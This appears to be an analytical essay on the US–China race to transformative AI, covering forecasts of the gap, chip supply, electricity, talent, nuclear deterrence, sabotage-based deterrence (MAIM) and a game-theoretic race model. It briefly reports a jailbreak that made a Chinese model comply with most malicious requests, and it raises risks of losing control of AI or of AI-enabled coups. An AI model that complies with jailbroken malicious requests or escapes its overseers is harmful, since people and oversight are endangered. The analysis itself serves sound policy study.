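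A joint slowdown wouldn't change which country reaches transformative AI first. If both countries paused for a year, China's seven-month lag would still be seven months. If both worked at half speed, the gap in capability would stay the same, but China would need 14 months to cover it instead of seven. This depends on China agreeing to the slowdown and on each country being able to verify that the other complies.

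### What slows China down

Chinese laboratories seem to spend less time on safety than American ones. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, though unpublished tests may exist. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. ChinaTalk also sees evidence that Chinese companies rush their models out, and partly for this reason adds about two months to its estimate of the true American lead.

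The smaller Chinese companies could hardly afford to wait. According to Mint, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise the money they need. If Beijing required longer tests, their models would come out later, but the companies could keep building better ones in the meantime, as American companies do.

The Chinese government regulates AI, mainly to control what it says to the public. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, finds it odd that a state so ready to suppress anything it considers harmful has not tried to slow AI research. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asked whether Beijing would license, lock down or simply allow a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Z.ai announced such a model in August and kept releasing models in the autumn, so Beijing does not appear to have imposed a general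 halt.

Beijing may have slowed its laboratories more by protecting China's chip industry. The H200 chips held up in Hong Kong would have increased China's compute by roughly 30%, which by the same scaling equals a little over a month of progress.

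## Forecasts of the gap and why they depend on the date

A slowdown would shorten the American lead, and how much that matters depends on how long the lead is when transformative AI is close. Forecasts of the lead in 2028 range from three months to two years, mainly because they make different assumptions about export controls. Most of the forecasters are also campaigning to influence those controls.

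### Forecasts from people with a stake in the answer

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, keeps China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It assumes that Washington enforces its chip controls poorly and that China starts pooling its chips in 2026. By late 2026 there was no public sign of pooling, and China was six to eight months behind, slightly more than in the scenario. The project had written that the American advantage in compute would be larger if China did not pool its chips, so its reasoning has held up better than its forecast of the gap. The project would prefer a treaty with China but, without one, wants much stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

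Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done neither, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic gives no probabilities, and it is campaigning for the policies in the first scenario.

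Since Anthropic published these scenarios in May 2026, the first has become somewhat more likely. The US government restricted chip rentals in November, and American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that hiding the reasoning cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which are useful for training programming agents. Anthropic also expects distillers to find ways around the new barriers.

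In July 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman that the American lead would expand over the next year. He had just said that China was staying six to eight months behind, so he was predicting a change in the trend. His forecast may assume that Washington will adopt the tighter controls he recommends.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) expected a closer race. It estimated from public ratings that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and thought they might outperform American ones at times or in some sectors. Kimi K3 ranked first on a coding leaderboard in July 2026, which fits the second prediction. But the overall lag in late 2026 was no shorter than Recorded Future had estimated the year before.

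American officials and their advisers have mostly estimated the current gap rather than forecast how it will change. David Sacks put it at six to nine months. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more".

Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories are not especially optimistic. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American companies within three to five years. The executives who complain about a shortage of compute also fear falling further behind.

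Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows how American companies have used similar fears. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2025, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". A small gap helps the case of both companies that oppose regulation and companies that want tighter controls on China. Forecasts from people without a policy to promote therefore deserve more weight, though the companies' estimates aren't necessarily wrong and most are close to Epoch's.

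### What independent forecasters expect

The forecasting group Sentinel's forecasts are easy to check because they concern specific levels of ability. In April 2026, its forecasters expected an open-source model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 15 December, on average, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index, about Mythos Preview's level, by March 2027. They therefore thought China would probably come close to matching Mythos Preview within a year of its April launch. One forecaster added that the trend suggested a Chinese model would reach that score, but that a chip shortage could interrupt the trend.

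The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* covers a prediction, to be graded in October 2026, that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major leaderboard. Leading in only one field would not count. Kimi K3 came close in July, when it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, but it soon dropped in the ranking. First place would have been weak evidence of a lasting lead, because rankings change with every release.

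An older question shows how much the wording matters. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on the forecasting platform Metaculus in January 2024. The 37 forecasters put the chance at 81%, and the question resolved as "yes" after only five weeks. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, so the question's definition of "frontier" must have been much looser than leading that index.

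### Two trends that point in opposite directions

In July 2026, scaling01 extrapolated past scores on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot to overtake Anthropic as early as February 2027. On Epoch's index, Chinese models were not projected to catch up at all.

The Artificial Analysis index stops at 100, so he fitted S-shaped curves, which flatten near the top. Chinese scores on it had been rising faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai were still improving faster after he stretched the scale to correct for the possibility that American models had reached the range where further points are harder to gain. He suggests that catching up may be easier than leading, that developers train for the popular tests in the index, and that distillation helps. He concedes that he had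 picked the two fastest Chinese companies, perhaps during a lucky period.

Epoch's index has no upper limit, so he fitted straight lines to it. Whether two such lines cross depends on the difference between their slopes, which is small and uncertain:

| Company | Points gained per year on Epoch's index |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, including Mythos Preview | 25.0 |
| Anthropic, without Mythos Preview | 18.1 |
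| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

A Chinese company that was six points behind and improved at Z.ai's pace would catch OpenAI in about three years. It would never catch Anthropic on either figure. "Never" here means only that the leader was improving faster when he drew the lines.

The results since July favour the Epoch projection. Moonshot trailed Anthropic by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of November, so the part of the forecast in which it overtakes Anthropic in February looks almost certain to fail, even though the index's new tests mean the old curve can't be checked exactly. The overtaking in late 2027 is still possible, though less likely than it seemed in July.

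On Epoch's index, scaling01's trend lines implied a Chinese lag of 6.1 months in July, and 80,000 Hours estimated it at six and a half months in December. scaling01 had also predicted that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, Z.ai on 31 December and Chinese models as a group by March 2027. By early December, almost eight months after Mythos Preview's launch, none of these dates had passed, and 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model to match it "within months". Z.ai had claimed in August to have matched it, but only at finding security flaws.

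A few months of data are too little to distinguish a permanent lag from one that will close in five years. Both projections also assume that the causes of past progress will continue, and for China the supply of chips is the cause most likely to change.

### Why a later arrival would favour China

The United States leads mainly because it has more advanced chips. China can't make many of its own yet, but it might by the 2030s, when American companies may also be short of electricity. The later transformative AI arrives, the more time China has to overcome its main disadvantage.

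Forecasts of the gap between the United States and China depend on when transformative AI arrives, and that date is uncertain. On Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates back. *AI 2027* put the crucial period in 2027 and 2028. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not step in. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also changed his most likely year from 2027 to 2028. A shift of two or three years affects the project's forecast of the gap, because it thought the American lead would be almost gone by 2030 if enforcement was weak.

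### How soon China could make its own advanced chips

The hardest step for China is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) can print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The extra passes cost money and introduce defects, which lower the yield (the share of chips that work).

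Low yields make Huawei's existing disadvantage worse. In 2025 its best AI server needed about twice as much wafer area as Nvidia's for the same computing power, according to the AI Futures Project, even though it used wafers from TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. If Huawei used SMIC's wafers instead, and SMIC's yield were half of TSMC's, it would need about four times as much wafer area as Nvidia.

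The server also needed twice as much memory, which came from South Korea's Samsung. High-bandwidth memory was Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026, so better lithography alone would not let it make many more AI chips. China would need to solve its memory and lithography problems at about the same time.

Estimates of when China will manage this differ by more than a decade:

- Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.
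- The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. If Washington enforces its rules strictly and extends them to more equipment and components, it expects a delay until the late 2030s.
- Chinese planners think catching up in chips will take ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten, and accept that their models may lag in the meantime.

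The estimates are more compatible than they look, because a first working chip comes well before mass production. If a Chinese EUV machine makes its first chips in 2030, it will still take years to raise yields and build enough machines.

China is far behind in chip production, since Huawei's 2026 output is only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's drive for self-sufficiency will threaten the American lead. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, because the usual argument against export controls is that they push China to build its own industry faster.

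### How fast China's stock of chips would have to grow

The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement would be cheap. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a budget of only about $200 million. The project cites a proposal by CNAS, a Washington think tank, to spend another $12 million on a chip registry with random checks and $45 million on modernising enforcement. It claims that strict enforcement would give the US a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond, rather than a slight lead in 2027 that falls to nearly zero by 2030.

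The first half of that claim looks too favourable to China. The United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2025. If the American stock triples in 2026 and China adds only Huawei's output, the ratio will be about 15 to 1 by the end of the year. The table shows the factor by which China's stock would then have to grow each year to equal the American stock.

| China draws level at the end of | American stock triples each year | American stock doubles each year | American stock grows by half each year |
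|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 2032 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2035 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Huawei's production almost doubled in 2026. If China's stock of compute doubled every year after that, it would equal the American stock in 2035 only if American growth slowed to 50% a year. Smuggled and licensed chips would bring the date forward. China also doesn't need equal compute to build models that are nearly as good, since it was only six to eight months behind with about a seventh as much. Even so, a gap of nearly zero by 2030 would require far more imported chips than China was getting in late 2026, or a national effort that pooled most of its supply. The project's own estimate that China will make many advanced chips only in the early 2030s also fits badly with the American lead vanishing by 2030.

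### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because China has less electricity per person and its industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

The AI Futures Project expects American companies to find enough power for the next two years, but power becomes a limit later. If American AI data centres drew 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and their demand doubled every year, they would need 80 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would be difficult but conceivable. By the end of 2030 they would need 640 gigawatts, more than the average output of all American power stations today. Growth would have to slow before then, even with unlimited chips.

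China has twice as much electricity as the United States, its data centres are much smaller, and it is adding generating capacity much faster. Having twice the electricity would by itself delay the same limit by only a year if data centres were growing equally fast in both countries, but together these advantages could leave China with spare power in the early 2030s, just as it starts making enough chips to use it. American construction may also slow for political reasons before the grid runs short, since in 2026 campaigners were already calling for bans on new data centres.

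### Talent

More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours notes that a growing number stay there to work. But Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-born researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year.

Chinese laboratories struggle to win such people back. They pay about an eighth as much as American laboratories, according to Qian, and have fewer chips for experiments. They are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

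These figures describe people who have already moved, and fewer are now following them. A Stanford report covered by Rogelberg found that few technical experts were still moving to the United States. Qian thinks any loss of talent would come too slowly to affect the frontier in the next few years. But by 2035, most working researchers will have chosen a country under the new conditions, and more of them may have chosen China. The effect would be smaller if AI systems were doing most of the research by then.

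### The expected gap by date

The table gives rough ranges for how far Chinese models would trail at the time transformative AI arrives. "Weak enforcement" means the controls as they worked in mid-2026, with widespread smuggling and rental abroad. "Strict enforcement" means that Washington stops most of this smuggling and rental, restricts more chipmaking equipment, and works with American companies to prevent most distillation. The November rental rule put American policy somewhere between the two.

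For 2027 and 2028, the ranges start from the lag in late 2026. Smuggled chips already in China would keep working, so strict enforcement would take time to have an effect, and Anthropic's 24-month gap is unlikely that soon. For 2029 and 2030, the gap under weak enforcement is longer than the AI Futures Project expects, because China's stock of chips is growing too slowly to close it. The later rows depend mostly on when China masters EUV and high-bandwidth memory, and they are much less certain.

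None of the ranges allows for a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Such an attack could stop America's stock of chips from growing, but it would not take away the chips the country already has. The ranges also leave out a sudden acceleration of AI research in one country, which could lengthen any of these gaps.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Weak enforcement | Strict enforcement |
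|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | China 3–8 months behind | China 8–16 months behind |
| 2029–2030 | China 2–8 months behind | China 12–24 months behind |
| 2031–2034 | Between China 6 months behind and China slightly ahead | China 6–24 months behind |
| 2035 or later | Either country could lead | Between China 24 months behind and no gap |

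## What a long lead would mean for the balance of power

If Washington enforced its chip controls strictly, China could be a year or two behind when transformative AI arrives. Some strategists think a lead of this length would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defined this in 2014 as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". A country could win most of its disputes with a rival and still fall far short of that standard.

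The argument that a long lead ends in domination has four steps:

1. The lead in time becomes a large gap in capability.
2. The leader turns its capability into military or economic power before the follower catches up.
3. The follower can't prevent this.
4. The leader uses its power to dominate the follower.

Bostrom's definition requires only the first three steps, because it concerns what a country could do. For the leader to actually dominate, all four have to hold. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones had held, would give the whole argument a 24% chance.

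### How large a gap would be decisive

Anthropic wants to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a lead of that size would let the leader's models complete tasks 10 to 100 times as long as the follower's. Automated AI research could widen the gap further for a time.

Nobody knows whether a long lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that supporters of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that makes everyone below it helpless. If AI improves gradually, a system at level 30 might be decisive against rivals at level 15 but not against rivals at level 29. Task length is also a poor measure of power. Once the follower's models can design a whole missile, it may matter little that the leader's models can handle a project 100 times as long.

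The leader could also lose its advantage if progress is very fast. A country has a decisive advantage only if someone there still controls the AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make losing control more likely.

### What Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, could find unknown flaws in software by itself and chain several together. An intelligence service could put such a model to strategic use immediately, without building a new factory. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) warned that such a model could widen the gap in countries' capabilities "overnight", but expected China to develop comparable technology.

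The advantage may not have lasted long, since about four months later Z.ai claimed to have a model that was equally good at finding flaws. Defenders also benefited. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Each repair protects both Chinese and American users, so a government that wants to keep a flaw as a weapon has to leave its own citizens exposed to it.

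Future models could do more damage. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind, according to The Washington Times (2025). The victim would still have its army and missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that states have had very mixed results trying to coerce nuclear-armed opponents with cyberattacks, sanctions or propaganda. This record predates attackers as capable as Mythos Preview, so it may understate what AI could achieve. Even so, better hacking helps most with stealing secrets and delaying an opponent's response, and much less with holding territory or forcing a government to give in.

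### How long new weapons would take

Anthropic expects that a state could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for software, such as a better program for coordinating drones that an army already owns, but new hardware takes longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. On that view, a lead in AI would lead to military dominance only slowly.

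Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the stock of machines, factories and other physical capital would double about once a year after AGI arrived. At that rate, a country with a one-year lead could double its stock before its rival began to do the same, and one with a two-year lead could quadruple it. Davidson later added that the doubling could be faster if AI software had gone through an intelligence explosion first.

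However, the United States would start from a smaller industrial base. It installs about a ninth as many industrial robots a year as China, so even if it quadrupled its installations, it would still install fewer than half as many.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

China's nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle to American domination. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities after absorbing a first strike is very hard to coerce over anything it considers vital. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways AI could remove that ability. AI could find all of a rival's weapons so that a single strike could destroy them, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or make missile defence work.

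Finding every weapon is very hard because seawater blocks radar, submarines are quiet compared with the ocean around them, and China also moves missiles around on trucks. AI could combine data from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors to narrow the search. But the defender can use cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that AI could help the side hiding weapons as much as the side looking for them, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate submarines.

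Even a small error rate would make a first strike reckless. Suppose China has 300 missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a 99.9% chance for each missile, it is 74%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify such a gamble:

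prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

π is the chance that the strike succeeds completely, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is small enough to ignore, a 5% chance of success requires a prize worth 19 times the damage. A 74% chance requires one worth about a third of it, and the damage could be the loss of several American cities. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since one good trick could save many missiles at once, and the attacker could not test the whole plan beforehand.

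Missile defence is no easier. Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, but states keep backup systems, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

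*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to give a military advantage decisive even against nuclear deterrents. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike even if a superintelligence planned it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved faster than China could respond, China might be vulnerable for a while. It might not notice the vulnerability, because the United States could get much better at analysing data it already collects without building anything visible. But a US president who acted on this advantage would be putting American cities at risk if the AI system's answer were wrong.

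Even if a long lead let the United States destroy only some of China's nuclear weapons, it could give the United States more leverage over China, though not dominance. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and a president who expected to lose two American cities instead of 20 might take more risks in a crisis.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

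Davidson's essay describes a way to gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. For a century or more, large and small economies have grown at roughly similar rates, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. After AGI, an economy could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

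output at time t = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. The table applies it to a leader with 60% of world output and a group of other countries with 40%, assuming that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Leader's growth since the start | Leader's output | Other countries' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
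| 2 times | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 10 times | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 100 times | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If the leader starts with half of world output or less, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

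Davidson's main doubt in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is whether the leader could stop other countries from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to them. To stop new technology from spreading, Washington would have to block many profitable sales, including to other democracies. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A reader replying to the essay on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because there would be no people left to recruit as spies. Fewer leaks would protect new software better than robots, which a buyer can take apart.

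Economic models also suggest that the length of the lead may not matter most. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of RAND simulated thousands of contests between two economies in which the leader had a head start of three to 24 months. Whatever the length of the head start, the two economies were converging again in about a fifth of the simulations. When capital could move quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% of those with a 24-month one. Of all the simulations that reached this gap, 96% included the assumption that a lead in AI technology reinforces itself.

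Sytsma drew the unknown values at random from wide ranges, so these percentages are not forecasts. More than 60% of the range for the crucial value assumed a self-reinforcing lead. Even in those simulations, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, so a lead of a year or two would not bring economic domination by itself.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. After it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and Japan surrendered, Americans debated how to use the monopoly. One option, described in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, was to build up the arsenal, threaten a nuclear attack and carry it out if necessary. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused. The monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union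 out of Eastern Europe or stop it from building a bomb.

The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to restraint. American leaders did not want another war or to look like the aggressor, and they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. The early bombs were also few and much weaker than later ones. The monopoly is good evidence that a country can have a long lead in a terrifying weapon without using it to dominate its rival.

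In some ways a lead in AI could be more powerful than a lead in atomic bombs. AI can help design its successor, which a bomb could not do. AI could also make its owner much richer, whereas a bomb is useful only for destruction and threats, so the leading country might come to dominate even if it would never start a war. At the pace of late 2026, a four-year lead would amount to just over 13 doublings in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

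Other differences favour the follower. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, while China has hundreds. AI also has to spread through an economy or an army before it has its full effect, whereas a bomb's effect is immediate.

A lead in AI is also harder to detect than a lead in nuclear weapons. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and some senior American officials still did not believe that the American monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A government might fail to notice that its rival had gained a decisive lead, or might go to war over a lead that did not exist.

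### What China could do about a long American lead

China would have reason to act before an American lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. A government that expects to be much weaker in two years may prefer a confrontation now, especially if its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. A confrontation could happen even if that government's fears were mistaken.

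Stealing model weights would be less dangerous than war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, the highest of which can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months' work could bring them to level four or five. But stolen weights would not give China the chips to run as many copies of a model as the United States could.

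Allies could not make up for that shortage. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a common view that coalitions would form to counterbalance a leader. But 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 is in the United States, so even a coalition of every other country would have less than two-fifths as much.

China could do more damage to the American lead by blockading Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips. If the American stock of chips would otherwise triple in a year, a blockade that stopped all new supply would leave it at a third of its expected size by the end of that year. But a blockade would achieve little if the United States already had enough chips to build transformative AI, which gives China a reason to act early if it acts at all. A blockade would also carry a high risk of war and reduce China's own supply of foreign chips.

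### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

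Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state racing to superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it. They could secretly disrupt training runs, attack data centres openly over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every government expects such a response, none will seriously try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The three think that the world is already close to this situation.

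Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think threats to sabotage AI projects could buy time for safety research and negotiation, but they doubt that deterrence would last. Better methods and chips would eventually let developers train dangerous systems without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. AI could also make large projects much better at resisting hackers and spies, so that only missiles could stop them. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous system was being trained there.

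MAIM would require a state to strike first, against a research project whose progress it could only guess at, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sytsma's simulations suggest that waiting for better evidence could be a mistake. When the follower acted only after the leader had become five times as rich, the strongest set of measures prevented a hundredfold gap in about 12% of simulations with self-reinforcing AI progress, compared with 93% of those without it. Sytsma modelled economic measures such as supply-chain controls, so the figures apply only loosely to sabotage.

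Racing carries a risk of nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence would be more or less dangerous than racing. JPMorganChase mentions a more defensive RAND proposal, the "rideout" strategy. Under it, the United States would try to make a rival less likely to attack its AI projects and prepare to limit the harm if the rival gained a military advantage from AI first.

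### Whether an American lead would be desirable

Anthropic argues that democracies should have a large lead because the country that builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work without ever refusing an order. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and monitor communications on a large scale. It also thinks China would negotiate more seriously about safety if China were far behind.

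Aschenbrenner argues in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead matters for safety because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in an American lead, but these arguments don't depend on that interest or require the lead to be decisive. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue.

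The argument against a lead this large is that nobody should have so much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that whoever controlled a decisive AI system could use it for malevolent ends, and might not represent the country that built it. Davidson thinks that if the United States does try to outgrow the rest of the world, a coup is one of the likelier causes. A small group could use obedient AI systems to run the government and then block the trade that helps other countries keep up. An American lead is safer than a Chinese one only as long as American institutions can restrain the people in charge.

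Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that any American government project plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage. The plan would have to be non-violent, let rivals keep their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that such a plan may be impossible, in which case the project should prioritize diplomacy. Beijing would also have to believe that the United States would follow the plan. Otherwise it would have the same reasons for theft, sabotage or war as if the United States meant to dominate it.

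## What near-simultaneous arrival would mean for the balance of power

If the United States and China reach transformative AI within a few months of each other, the first may not have time to gain a decisive advantage. Some people find this reassuring because, if neither country can dominate the other, neither has much reason to rush or to attack the other's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing a race to AGI is much less frightening if the loser can catch up.

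Others consider near parity the most dangerous case. When two rivals are close, a delay of a few weeks could change who finishes first, so both have a reason to skip safety work.

The disagreement is mostly about how much a lead of a few months would matter. A three-month lead could decide a great deal if AI has automated research and three months bring years of progress. If it would decide nothing, taking risks for it makes no sense, but a government that wrongly believes it is decisive could still take enormous risks to get it.

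### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pessimistic view mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

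A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the least able team can match the most able by skipping every precaution, but if µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

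Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The follower would take that gamble, since it would have almost a 20% chance of success and nothing to lose. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

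If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. The follower would have to drop to 0.3 to overtake it, and a 30% chance of success is worth no more to the follower than losing (0.6 × 0.5). The chance of disaster is now 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its advantage in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.25 |
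|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Near parity is therefore the most dangerous situation in this model, but how dangerous depends heavily on enmity.

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also compared what happens when teams know different amounts. The table gives the average risk for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

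| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 2, enmity 0.5 | µ = 1, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

The first column contains a zero because a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut safety when µ is 2 and enmity is 1. Such a team expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out. A team that knows its rival is close can see that it would benefit from cutting safety.

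In the last column, the risk is lower when each team knows both teams' capabilities than when it knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge can reduce the risk when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference to who wins.

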